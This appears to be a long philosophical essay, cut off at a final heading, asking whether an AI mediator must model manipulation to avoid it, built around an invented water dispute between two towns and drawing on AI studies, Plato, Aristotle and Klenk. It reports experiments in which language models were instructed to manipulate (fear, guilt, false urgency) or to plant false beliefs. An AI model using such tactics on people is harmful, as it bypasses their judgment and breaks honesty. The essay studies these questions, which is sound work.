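# Whether avoiding manipulation requires an AI to model manipulation

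## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI systems now advise people about money and health, discuss politics with them and help them settle disputes. Every such system affects what people believe and choose, and some may do so by manipulation. Preventing this is one aim of AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm. To reliably avoid manipulating people, a system might need a model of manipulation, meaning an internal way to tell which of its possible statements would manipulate the listener. Developers could try to leave this knowledge out if it isn't needed, but if it is, a trustworthy adviser must have knowledge that would also help a dishonest one.

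### Two towns and a river

Two towns that share a river might ask an AI mediator to help them reach an agreement about water. The downstream town takes its drinking water from the river, which runs low in dry summers, and it wants the upstream town to release water from its reservoir when that happens. The upstream town wants payment, and the two councils have argued about the price for years. The mediator speaks to each council separately and has to choose what to tell each one, in what order and in what words. For instance, if it tells the upstream council how badly the last drought frightened people downstream, that council may raise its price.

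Simple versions of such a mediator already exist. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, built one from two of OpenAI's GPT-5 language models and tested it on a simulated dispute over a basketball jersey. People played the seller, and another AI system played the buyer. After every message, the smaller model rated how much the dispute needed a mediator, from one to ten, and if the rating was above seven, the larger model wrote a message. The mediator had access to each side's priorities. On a scale from zero to one, negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from an average of 0.24 before the mediator intervened to 0.18 afterwards, while novice human mediators produced no significant drop. The AI mediator did not significantly reduce the number of disputes that ended in deadlock.

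Hale and Gratch told their mediator to stay neutral and guide the parties towards a voluntary agreement, as human mediators are commonly expected to do. But calming an angry seller is itself a way of changing someone's mind. Neither the emotion scores nor the number of deals can show whether a particular calming message respected the seller's judgment.

The same difficulty arises on the river. The downstream council will vote tomorrow on a draft agreement, and the mediator could send it this summary:

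> In nine summers out of ten the river carries enough water for your town. In the tenth it falls short for about two weeks, as it did when the taps ran dry. Under the draft agreement the upstream town would release stored water in those weeks, and you would pay a yearly fee for this.

Or it could send this one:

> Remember when the taps ran dry. The river falls short like that for about two weeks, one summer in ten. Under the draft agreement, the upstream town would release stored water in those weeks. You would pay a yearly fee for this, and the river carries enough water in the other nine summers.

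Both messages contain the same true facts. The councillors lived through the drought and already believe that such summers come far more often than they do. If they are frightened, they will accept the fee without asking whether it is fair. The first message gives them what they need to correct their mistake and judge the price, while the second feeds the fear that stops them from judging it. The verdict could change if the councillors had never seen a drought and dismissed the risk, because they might then need the second message to take a real danger seriously.

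### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence is any effect that a message has on what a person believes, wants or does. A weather forecast has influence, and so do both messages to the council. Persuasion is deliberate influence on beliefs or choices, legitimate or not. Manipulation, as a first approximation, is influence that works by bypassing or misusing the judgment of the person it targets. Coercion leaves the target's judgment intact but reduces their options, as would happen if the upstream town threatened to cut off the downstream council's water.

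In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions. They treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion and contrast it with rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons and lets them weigh these themselves. They also require manipulation to be deliberate. Some philosophers drop that condition, and it is awkward to apply to software, whose intentions are unclear at best.

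Philosophers agree on many examples of manipulation but not on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) begins with Irving, who has failed to change Tonya's mind by giving her reasons and now considers ten other tactics. One is to direct her attention to something she fears about her own plan and then heighten the fear, much as the second river message does.

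A manipulator does not have to lie. Some evidence suggests that patients accept an operation more readily when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die. The two figures are equivalent, and philosophers dispute whether a surgeon who deliberately picks the encouraging one manipulates the patient. An appeal to fear does not prove manipulation, since graphic warnings about smoking appeal to fear and are not obviously manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues count an appeal to fear as a manipulative tactic when it stirs up excessive emotion by exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones. The second river message contains no invented dangers and gives the right odds. It exaggerates only if opening with the dry taps counts as exaggeration, and a program that checked each sentence for truth would not flag it.

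### Theory of mind

To foresee how the council will take a message, the mediator has to work out what the councillors believe and fear. Psychologists call this theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and other mental states to people. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who showed a chimpanzee called Sarah videotapes of a person struggling with a problem, such as bananas hanging out of reach. Sarah then chose between photographs, and picked the one showing the solution in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff suggested that she understood what the person was trying to do, though they granted that the experiment alone could not rule out simpler explanations. They called the ability a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and attributing them yields predictions.

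A standard test of theory of mind uses a story about a false belief. A boy called Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. To predict where Maxi will look, a listener has to distinguish Maxi's belief from the facts. Leading language models match people on many tests of theory of mind, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), but small changes to a test's format can spoil their performance. An AI system's human model is the part that predicts what people think, want or will do, whether or not it works anything like human theory of mind.

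An agent can use theory of mind to inform people or to mislead them. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) give the example of an assistant that points its user to the latest flight data, so that the user correctly expects a friend's plane to be late. A company's AI agent could use the same kind of planning to keep journalists from suspecting that a new product exists. In their experiment, models tried to give characters particular true or false beliefs by moving characters and objects between rooms to control which events each character saw. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to do better than the human participants. False beliefs were harder for both people and models to produce, which makes sense because the planner must also stop the character from seeing the truth.

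### Capability and disposition

A system's capability is what it can do if someone directs it to. Its disposition is what it tends to do across situations, given what it can do. Research on children shows why the two need to be distinguished. Children with a better theory of mind tend to lie more, and lie better, about whether they cheated in a guessing game. Yet *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors*, a study of lying and cheating at primary-school age, also cites a finding by O'Connor and Evans that preschoolers who scored higher on theory-of-mind tasks were less likely to cheat in the first place. The link with lying is also inconsistent. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 young children three times, about four months apart. Children who understood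 that other people can want and know different things later lied more, but an understanding of false beliefs did not predict later lying.

An AI model with the same abilities can use manipulative tactics much more or less often depending on its instructions. Akbulut and colleagues varied only the instructions they gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which discussed public policy with volunteers. When they told it to use manipulative tactics in pursuit of a hidden goal, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one of eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. When they gave it the hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone, the figure was 8.8%. In simulated conversations, where a second model played the volunteer, the rates were 64.5% and 22.3%, and only 1.9% when they told the model simply to help the person decide.

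The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because a language model did the counting. It agreed with expert labels on about 95% of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57% of a set with many borderline cases. The experiment also shows that trying to manipulate is different from succeeding, so a mediator could be inclined to manipulate but bad at it. Telling the model to manipulate often changed no more minds than giving it the hidden goal alone, and people whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were, if anything, less likely to adopt the model's view.

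### Four senses of modelling manipulation

Someone who claims the river mediator must "model manipulation" could mean any of four things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

The least demanding is that the system carries information that distinguishes manipulative messages from others. Something in its internal activity would differ between the two drafts to the council, even if the system had no word for the difference. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment that found similar information about beliefs. Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave false-belief stories to two small language models and trained simple classifiers (probes) on the models' internal activity. The probes could identify what the character in the story believed and, separately, what was true in the story. A probe for manipulation would be trained to identify which of the mediator's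 drafts was manipulative. Success would prove that the information is there, but further experiments would be needed to find out whether the mediator uses it.

A system could also have an explicit concept of manipulation. It could then sort messages into manipulative and acceptable ones, give reasons for its verdicts, and apply the concept to new kinds of dispute. A mediator with a good concept of manipulation might still misjudge the downstream council because it did not know about the drought.

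Predicting how a message will affect a given mind is a different skill. Here the mediator predicts that these councillors, after reading about dry taps, will accept the fee without questioning it. It can predict this without classifying the message as manipulation, much as a salesman may know which remark will close a sale without considering whether it is fair.

A model can recognise a state of mind and still fail to predict what follows from it. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave short stories to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. It identified the characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing between two possible answers. When the prompt included a reminder of the character's mental state, accuracy rose to 63.2%. The gap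 was far smaller on another of their tests, so it depends on the model and the task. Still, a mediator that can correctly report that the council is afraid may be unable to predict how the council will vote.

In the last sense, modelling manipulation means being able to compose manipulative messages, which takes more skill than recognising them. Many people can recognise a guilt trip but would be bad at producing one. But composing manipulative messages may take less understanding than it seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different notifications and page designs and keeps whichever ones make users do more of what its owner wants. The algorithm has no concept of manipulation, yet some of its choices might well count as manipulation if a person had made them on purpose.

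### Two simple answers

One simple answer is that the mediator must understand manipulation in order to avoid it. If the system can't tell the frightening message from the informative one, nothing stops it from choosing the frightening one when that message looks better on other grounds, such as the chance of a signed agreement. On this view, a trustworthy mediator has much of a manipulator's skill, and its safety depends on its disposition not to use that skill.

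The opposite answer is that a mediator is safest if it has no model of manipulation. A system with no model of what frightens the council cannot deliberately frighten it. Safety would then depend on the system lacking a capability, and much less on its disposition.

The answer could be yes for one sense of modelling and no for another. The mediator might need to encode information about which messages are manipulative without needing an explicit concept of manipulation. It might also need to predict how the council will react to a sentence about dry taps, yet be unable to write a sentence that would panic the council.

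## The argument, premise by premise

The view that a mediator must understand manipulation in order to avoid it rests on an argument with four premises:

1. An influence can manipulate although nothing in its source represents it as manipulative.
2. So a system that speaks freely and reliably avoids manipulation must tell manipulative influences from others.
3. Telling them apart takes a model of how messages act on the target.
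4. That model, with the power to choose messages, is enough to manipulate.

The conclusion is that an AI can reliably avoid manipulating people only if it is competent at persuasion and disposed not to misuse that competence. If the river mediator speaks freely to both councils for years and reliably avoids manipulating them, then it could have manipulated them, but its disposition prevented it. The converse doesn't follow, because a swindler has the same competence. A mediator's skill is therefore no evidence that anyone should trust it.

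"Modelling" takes on a more demanding meaning as the argument proceeds. In premise 2, it means only that the system carries information that distinguishes manipulative messages from others. In premise 3, it means predicting how a message will affect a particular listener, and in premise 4 it means being able to manipulate. Someone could accept that the mediator must carry the information and still deny that it must be able to manipulate anyone.

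### Manipulation that nobody planned

Suppose developers trained the mediator on records of past negotiations, and it learned to open with the kind of sentence that had most often come before a signed agreement. It now opens its summary for the downstream council by mentioning the dry taps. It has no representation of that sentence as frightening, or as a way around the councillors' judgment. The summary still affects the councillors just as it would if a cunning human negotiator had written it.

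Commercial websites offer real cases. *Rethinking Manipulation*, a Cardiff University blog post, argues that many troubling online influences are not accidental, even though nobody intends them, because they have a function. One example is the "roach motel", a design that makes a subscription hard to cancel. Its function, locking users in, explains the design. Another is a recommender system whose function is to keep people engaged. The recommender supports premise 1 better because it can learn from clicks alone what holds people's attention. With the roach motel, someone at the company probably knew what a hidden cancel button would do, so if the company counts as the source of the influence, something in the source did represent it as manipulative.

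Anyone who defines manipulation as deliberate, as Akbulut and colleagues do, can deny premise 1. On that definition, the mediator trained on past negotiations does not manipulate the council, and a system that represents nothing as manipulative never manipulates anyone, whatever it sends. But the councillors are still just as frightened. Replacing "manipulation" in the argument with "influence that gets round a person's judgment, whether or not anyone intends it" makes premise 1 hard to dispute.

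### What "reliably" adds

Premise 2 would be false without the word "reliably", because a mediator can avoid manipulation by luck. For example, it might only ever send one message and happen to pick the informative summary. Reliability also covers cases that never came up. A reliable mediator avoids the frightening summary with this council, and would have avoided other wordings with a council whose members had different fears.

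Philosophers who study the logic of action distinguish refraining from merely not doing something. For example, nobody makes it true that it is either raining or not raining, but nobody refrains from doing so either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inaction versus Refraining/Forebearing* gives two analyses of refraining. On the first, an agent refrains from an act when she brings it about, through what she does instead, that she does not perform it. On the second, which Georg Henrik von Wright proposed in 1963, she refrains when she is able to do something and does not do it. The two analyses are provably equivalent in some formal systems.

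In this argument, "avoids manipulation" has to mean only that the system does not manipulate, for whatever reason. A program that can send nothing except the date of the next meeting very reliably avoids manipulation in this sense. Defenders of the argument can't define "avoids" as "refrains from" in von Wright's sense, because whoever refrains from something is able to do it, so the conclusion would follow from the definition. The conclusion would then leave open whether a mediator without the ability to manipulate could be just as safe.

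Because of such programs, premise 2 applies only to a system that "speaks freely", meaning one that can choose manipulative messages as well as others. Developers can avoid the premise by removing manipulative messages from the system's options. They can also have a person or a separate program check each message before it is sent. The combined system then distinguishes manipulative messages from others, even though the part that writes the messages does not.

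A third way to resist premise 2 is to give the mediator a different target, such as a standard of clear and honest explanation, and hope that messages that meet it are not manipulative. If they aren't, the standard separates manipulative messages from others, and a system that applies it carries the information that premise 2 calls for. If that is all the premise requires, it is almost impossible to deny, but it gives little reason to think that the system understands manipulation in any richer sense.

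### Ten messages

An invented example shows what is lost by not detecting the difference. Suppose residents ask the mediator ten questions about the draft agreement, all equally often, and it has one answer to each. The answers are equally useful. Three of them, such as the date of the vote, never manipulate anyone. Each of the other seven manipulates one listener in five. The answer about droughts, for instance, might inform most residents but overwhelm those who remember the dry taps.

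A mediator that can't tell when a risky answer would manipulate someone uses all ten answers with everyone. Seven questions in ten get a risky answer, and a fifth of those answers are manipulative, so it manipulates in 14% of exchanges. If its developers limited it to the three safe answers, it would never manipulate, but it would lose seven of its ten answers.

They could instead screen the seven risky answers with a detector that catches 90% of manipulative uses and wrongly blocks 10% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 questions, 300 get a safe answer. For the other 700, the answer would be manipulative in 140 cases and harmless in 560. The detector lets through 14 of the manipulative uses and 504 of the harmless ones, so the mediator sends 818 answers in total, 14 of them manipulative.

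| Mediator | Questions it answers | Share of its answers that manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Gives all ten answers to everyone | 100% | 14% |
| Gives only the three safe answers | 30% | 0% |
| Screens the seven risky answers | about 82% | about 1.7% |

Whether the screening mediator counts as reliable depends on the standard. If twenty residents ask one question each, it has about a 75% chance of manipulating none of them, compared with about 5% for the mediator that screens nothing. That might be good enough for questions about a water fee, but if a million residents each asked one question, it would still manipulate about 14,000 of them. If "reliably" means "never", only the mediator with three answers qualifies, and it needs no knowledge of manipulation. So the argument needs a standard that an imperfect detector can meet.

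A system that does not model people is safe only if some fixed set of messages is safe to send to anyone and is enough for its job. Such a set may not exist, because even the date of the vote could put unfair pressure on a resident who panics at deadlines. Whether the set is enough depends on the job. A program that books appointments can manage with a few stock sentences, but a mediator that may not discuss droughts is of little use to these towns. The loss is 70% only if no safe answer can replace a risky one. If the ten messages were ten wordings of the same answer, the mediator could send a safe wording every time and lose nothing. To deny premise 2 for a particular job, then, someone has to find safe wordings for everything the job requires.

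### Knowing the listener

The example also shows why premise 3 is appealing. Each risky answer is harmless to four listeners in five, but its words are the same for all of them, so a detector that reads only the text must either block the drought answer for everyone or allow it for everyone. If such a detector blocks six of the seven risky answers, the mediator can answer only 40% of questions, and 5% of its answers still manipulate. Both figures are worse than with the detector in the table, which could reach its error rates only by using information about the listener.

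That information might be very simple. If only people who lived through the drought are vulnerable to the drought answer, the detector needs only one fact about each resident. This counts as a model of how the message acts on its target, but a crude one that would be of little use to a manipulator. The term "persuasive competence" in the conclusion suggests a richer model. To support that conclusion, a defender of the argument has to show that crude models fail in realistic conversations, where people's fears vary and nobody has listed them in advance.

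Premise 3 is also open to counterexamples. A mediator can catch some manipulative messages by checking facts. If a draft includes the false claim that the offer expires tonight, the mediator can catch it by checking the deadline. And if manipulation depends on the speaker's intent, a speaker could avoid it by examining its own aims, without predicting anyone's reaction. But neither check would separate the two summaries for the downstream council if the mediator aims only to inform people, because both summaries are true and they differ in how they affect frightened readers.

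### From telling apart to manipulating

The idea behind premise 4 is that a mediator that can predict which residents the drought answer would manipulate could send it to exactly those residents. It would need no new knowledge to do so, only a reason to use its predictions to manipulate people instead of to avoid manipulating them.

The word "enough" in that premise obscures several gaps. A detector might predict that an answer will bypass a resident's judgment without predicting what the resident will do, whereas a manipulator usually wants a particular result, such as a vote for the higher fee. The small Llama model that Saxena and colleagues tested had a similar gap between recognising states of mind and predicting behaviour.

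The range of messages matters too. Someone with a perfect model of every resident but only the ten stock answers could manipulate at most one listener in five with any one answer. To do better, they would have to write new messages. Premise 4 is most plausible for a system that writes fluently and predicts reactions well, as a capable mediator would, and much less plausible for a detector that only labels other people's drafts.

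### The arithmetician who lies

The ancient idea that honesty and deceit draw on the same knowledge is the subject of Plato's *Lesser Hippias*, a short dialogue between Socrates and the travelling teacher Hippias. Scholars have doubted that Plato wrote it, but Benjamin Jowett, who translated it, thought the case for its authenticity was stronger.

Hippias holds that Homer made Achilles truthful and Odysseus a wily liar, and that the truthful man and the liar are opposites. Socrates asks him to imagine being asked what three times seven hundred is. Hippias is good at arithmetic, so he could give the right answer sooner than anyone. He could also give wrong answers "always and uniformly", in the Perseus Digital Library's translation. A man who knew no arithmetic and wanted to lie would sometimes tell the truth by accident. So the person best able to lie about numbers is also best able to tell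 the truth about them, and Socrates finds the same in geometry and astronomy.

This supports the argument's point about reliability. The ignorant man fails as a liar because he cannot tell which answers are false. Similarly, a well-meaning mediator that cannot tell which messages are manipulative will sometimes manipulate by accident.

Socrates overlooks an exception. A man who cannot multiply could answer "one" every time, and he would never tell the truth as long as he was asked only to multiply whole numbers larger than one. Like the mediator with three safe answers, he is perfectly reliable because he has a fixed set of answers that are all the kind he wants. But he is useless as a deceiver, since nobody would believe him.

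The dialogue does not support premise 3. Hippias begins by saying that liars have the power to deceive people, but Socrates soon speaks only of the power to say false things. Knowing arithmetic is enough to say something false about three times seven hundred. To deceive a customer about a bill, a shopkeeper also has to know what the customer will fail to check.

Socrates then argues that a runner who runs slowly on purpose is better than one who can't run fast, and that an archer who misses on purpose is better than one who can't aim. By the same reasoning, whoever does wrong on purpose, "if there be such a man", must be the good man. Hippias refuses to accept this conclusion, and Socrates admits that he can't accept it either.

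In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle called the proof misleading because it counts anyone who is able to deceive as false. He held that a false man is one who is ready to tell falsehoods and fond of telling them for their own sake. He also objected to the comparison with bodily skills. A man who pretends to limp is better off than a lame man, but a man who chose to be lame would presumably be worse, and the same goes for character. His reply depends on distinguishing capability from disposition. Without that distinction, a mediator that could manipulate the council but never did would count as a manipulator.

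### Powers for opposites

Elsewhere in the same work, Aristotle explains in general terms why knowledge can serve opposite ends. A hot thing can only heat, but medicine can produce both health and disease because it is a kind of knowledge, and knowledge consists in an account of what something is. The same account explains both the thing and its absence, "only not in the same way". Medicine is primarily about health, and it explains disease as the removal of health.

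Aristotle argues that a hot thing must heat anything it meets that it can heat, but that knowledge can't work this way. If a doctor's knowledge took effect automatically, the doctor would heal and harm a patient at the same moment. Something else must decide between the two, which Aristotle calls "desire or will". Similarly, knowing how messages affect the council does not determine which message the AI mediator sends, so its disposition must. Aristotle places the deciding desire in a living soul, but in an AI system, whatever its training and instructions lead it to pursue must play that role.

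Scholars disagree about how directly knowledge of this kind produces its effects. Many read Aristotle as saying that medicine is itself a power to bring about either health or disease. *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* (2026) argues that using medical knowledge, strictly speaking, means only understanding health or disease. On this reading, the doctor works out how to bring about health or disease in a particular patient, and her desire then produces the change. The doctor is able to harm on either reading, but on the second she must first do this practical reasoning, all of which premise 4 includes in "the power to choose messages".

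*Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* also explains why Aristotle gives health priority over disease. Health is a single condition, which ancient doctors understood as a balance of elements in the body. There are innumerable ways to lose that balance, and its absence is all that diseases have in common. If manipulation is related to honest explanation as disease is to health, a system could learn what a good explanation is and recognise manipulation as a departure from it, without studying manipulative techniques separately. It might then be a poor manipulator, just as someone can know that poison upsets the body's balance without knowing which poison to use. Aristotle remarks that being able to do something does not imply being able to do it well. But nobody has shown that manipulation is related to explanation in this way.

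In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle limits the claim about opposites to sciences and abilities. He excludes states of character such as justice, which disposes people to act justly but not unjustly. He therefore gives no reason to infer from someone's honesty alone that she has a deceiver's skill. That inference also requires showing that honest conduct takes knowledge that would be useful for deceiving people. Premises 2 and 3 are supposed to show the equivalent for manipulation, which Aristotle's theory of powers cannot do.

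### The speaker and the sophist

The first chapter of Aristotle's *Rhetoric* is the ancient text closest to the mediator's situation, because it is about moving an audience. Aristotle says it is wrong to sway a judge by anger, envy or pity, and compares this to warping a carpenter's rule before using it. This is close to the idea that manipulation misuses a person's judgment. He also holds that a speaker should be able to argue both sides of a question but should not do so in practice, since nobody should make people believe what is wrong. He says the same art discerns both real and apparent means of persuasion, and that a sophist has the same ability as an honest speaker but a different moral purpose.

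These remarks support the conclusion's picture of a trustworthy persuader, who shares a skill with the dishonest one but uses it for a different purpose. They support premise 2 much less. Aristotle's two reasons for learning to argue both sides are to see the facts clearly and to be able to refute an opponent who argues unfairly. He does not say that a speaker who skipped this training would mislead people by accident.

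The same chapter describes a safeguard that does not depend on the speaker's skill or purpose. Some courts, including the Areopagus in Athens, forbade speakers to talk about anything beside the point. If every court did so, Aristotle writes, people who write handbooks on stirring up emotion would have nothing to say. Such a rule works like the limit to three safe answers, and it suits a trial about whether something happened better than a negotiation, where the parties also have to decide what is fair. Aristotle thought that political assemblies needed the rule less, because people deciding about their own interests can guard against irrelevant talk themselves. The downstream councillors are deciding about their own town's water, but their memory of the drought makes it harder for them to guard against such talk.

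## What counts as manipulation, and what avoiding it would take

The definition of manipulation determines whether the mediator manipulates the downstream council by opening with the dry taps, and what the mediator would have to know to avoid it. Philosophers and lawmakers have proposed several definitions. Avoiding manipulation would require a detailed model of the councillors' minds under some of them and almost no model under others.

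Three cases help to test them. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she should. She cancels the trip. In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk borrows this example from a colleague, Anne Barnhill.

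Klenk uses two cases in *Interpersonal Manipulation* to argue that manipulation does not have to involve trickery. In one, a politician who doesn't care about the environment discovers that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election. In the other, a school cafeteria manager puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to pick it up.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. Its full definition is intentionally and covertly influencing a person's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting them.

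The definition fits the cafeteria well, because pupils who reach for the salad don't realise that its position affected their choice. Susser and colleagues call this kind of arrangement plausibly manipulative, though its benefits might justify it. They don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, since labels encourage people to reflect. The definition also fits some online advertising. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements. If a company did target advertisements this way, a teenager could hardly find out why one had appeared at that moment. Finally, the definition separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which people usually notice.

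Mike isn't trying to hide anything, so he is an obvious counterexample to Susser and colleagues' view that manipulation, strictly speaking, succeeds only if the target is unaware of it. They suspect that people who seem to manipulate openly have usually tried to hide their strategy and failed. That explanation doesn't fit Mike, and it doesn't fit a case by Moti Gorin in which a man is competing for a promotion with a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her and praises drunkenness until she relapses, and he makes no secret of his purpose.

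Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to stay hidden, whether a salesman manipulates depends on how alert his customer is. If a car buyer noticed the salesman playing on his pride, there would be no manipulation for him to resist. Victims would also seem partly at fault for not noticing, and governments might decide to educate the public and leave the manipulators alone. Defining manipulation as attempted hidden influence would solve this problem, but it would still leave out Mike.

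To comply with this definition, the mediator would have to predict what the councillors will notice. They might notice that a warning is exaggerated but not that the order of the sentences affects them. Alternatively, the mediator could explain its methods, for instance by telling the council that it mentions the drought first because councils then sign more often. To do this, it would need a model of itself more than of the councillors, and a mediator that learned its opening from old records has no model of itself.

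Openness may also protect people less than one would hope. Klenk imagines Zaire, an online marketing expert who sees more and more ads for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore the ads, but she still begins to doubt her plans.

### Trickery

In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating people means trying to get theirs "to fall short of these ideals". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it is inappropriate to the situation. Attention falls short if someone dwells on something less relevant to their choice.

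Shakespeare's Iago is the standard example. He gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and irrational emotions, and he seems to do the same kind of thing each time. The definition also explains what might be wrong with the frightening summary for the downstream council. All its sentences are true, but it makes the councillors dwell on the drought when they should be thinking about the fee.

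Whether an influence counts as manipulation depends largely on whose ideals are used to judge it. Noggle chose the influencer's own, by analogy with lying, which depends on what the speaker believes to be false. By that standard, Mike doesn't manipulate Janice, because he thinks she ought to feel extremely guilty. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, prefer an objective standard, under which Mike does manipulate her if the guilt he causes is excessive.

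The choice of definition matters even more for an AI system. A mediator with no view about how frightened the councillors should be cannot try to make them more frightened than they should be. It therefore does not manipulate them on Noggle's definition, and premise 1 fails, as it does on any definition that requires manipulation to be deliberate. Developers could avoid manipulation under such a definition by keeping their system from learning anything about appropriate fear, which would do nothing to protect the councillors.

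If the ideals are instead objective and manipulation requires no intention, the mediator would have to know how much fear a one-in-ten summer warrants, how much these councillors already feel and how much a particular summary would add. This is close to the rich model of the listener that premise 3 calls for.

Klenk argues that the trickery account misses too many cases of manipulation. The politician's voters accept good arguments, as they should. The cafeteria manager wants pupils to eat well, and at most he accepts their lack of reflection as a side effect. A defender could reply that the voters also come to believe, falsely, that the politician cares about the environment. But that reply fails if they never thought about her motives and just found her arguments convincing. Klenk also describes a husband who cooks badly and tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats her lunch.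 He seems to manipulate her without trying to give her a false belief or an inappropriate emotion.

### Pressure

The husband puts pressure on his wife, and some philosophers count pressure as a form of manipulation in its own right. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. They describe a patient who isn't convinced he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor has made clear she will be upset if he doesn't. He could refuse, but it would be awkward. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver say pressure becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them.

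This account covers nagging, peer pressure and Mike's guilt trip, which makes it emotionally harder to go to New York. But it can't cover all manipulation, since Iago misleads Othello without pressuring him. Most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure therefore say only that some manipulation takes this form. Joel Rudinow counted pressure as manipulative only when manipulators aim it at a weakness they think will leave the target unable to resist.

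A mediator could avoid many kinds of pressure without modelling anybody's mind, by following a rule never to repeat a request after a refusal and never to express disappointment. Warnings are harder to handle with a rule. If the upstream town really will walk away on Friday, the downstream council needs to know. But the same warning is pressure if the mediator proposed the Friday deadline to hurry the council. To tell these cases apart, the mediator needs to know who created the deadline, which is a fact about the negotiation. On Rudinow's definition, it would also need to know the listener's weaknesses, such as a tendency to panic at deadlines.

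Noggle has since tried to cover both trickery and pressure with one definition. His Mistake Account (2025), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery leads people to adopt a faulty state of mind, and pressure leads them to act against their better judgment, as when someone gives in to nagging while still thinking he shouldn't.

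Pressure may not always work this way. Klenk describes Taylor, who hates drinking but has found a cheap room in a fraternity house and drinks with the others to keep it. If Taylor decides that the room is worth the drinking, he is following his own judgment, and the Mistake Account can't explain why the pressure on him seems manipulative. A mediator complying with this account would need to know what each councillor would judge best, which is far harder than following a rule against nagging.

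### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own account, in *(Online) Manipulation*, gives two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for manipulation. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing so. A manipulator would have chosen the same method even if it had shown the person no reasons.

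For Klenk, anything that makes people more likely to act on their reasons because they recognise them counts as revealing reasons. A picture or a display of emotion can do this without an argument. The mediator could therefore mention the dry taps to a council that had never seen a drought, if it did so to help the council understand the danger.

The politician is the best case for this account. She uses good arguments only because they win votes, and would switch to insults if they worked better. Klenk compares manipulators like her to people who talk without caring whether what they say is true. In the Cardiff University post, he extends the account to machines by replacing the manipulator's aim with a function. The function of YouTube's "watch next" algorithm is to keep people watching, and it chooses videos to do that rather than to show anyone a reason to watch them. He also stopped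 calling manipulation "careless", because the word suggested laziness and many manipulators plan carefully.

All three test cases count as manipulation on this account, provided the cafeteria manager chose his arrangement only because it works. The account's breadth is also its main weakness. Parents who get a small child to do something without explaining why would count as manipulators too. Klenk accepts this because he thinks manipulation is often permissible. But it is hard to say what the politician has done to her voters' judgment, because they heard good arguments and followed them. Mike's case is also less clear than Klenk suggests, because Mike may sincerely think his fear gives Janice a reason to stay, and he tells her about it. Klenk acknowledges that his account might classify too much generative AI as manipulative.

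If the account is right, a system that takes no account of reasons manipulates by default whenever its function is to change what people do. A mediator built only to obtain signatures manipulates the council even when it happens to send the informative summary. To stop, it needs a model of reasons more than a model of manipulation. It has to know the reasons for and against the fee, but it doesn't need to know how to frighten people. It still has to know something about its listeners, because a summary that helps one council see its reasons might distract another from them. Premise 3 therefore still holds, though the mediator now has to predict what will help people understand.

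A model of reasons is not enough, since the politician presumably has an excellent one. The reasons also have to determine what the system says. This is hard to detect by labeling messages, because a sincere candidate could give the politician's speech word for word. Developers would have to test the mediator's choices instead. For example, they could put it in a situation where the frightening summary would win more signatures and the informative one would explain more, and see which it sends. Klenk suggests a test of this kind, which compares the method an influencer chose with one chosen to reveal reasons.

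On Klenk's account, limiting what a system can say is also less likely to prevent manipulation. He imagines someone who can influence Mr Spock, the logical officer from *Star Trek*, only by sending him written proofs. Proofs always show Spock reasons, yet Klenk thinks the sender could still manipulate him. In *Interpersonal Manipulation* he therefore adds the condition that, to avoid manipulating, an influencer must choose a method that in fact reveals reasons. But the proofs meet that condition, so it does not obviously explain how the sender could manipulate Spock. Taken literally, it also implies that a sincere teacher manipulates her class if her explanation confuses them. The definition in *(Online) Manipulation* avoids that result, because the teacher does not disregard whether her pupils understand.

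### How much intention manipulation needs

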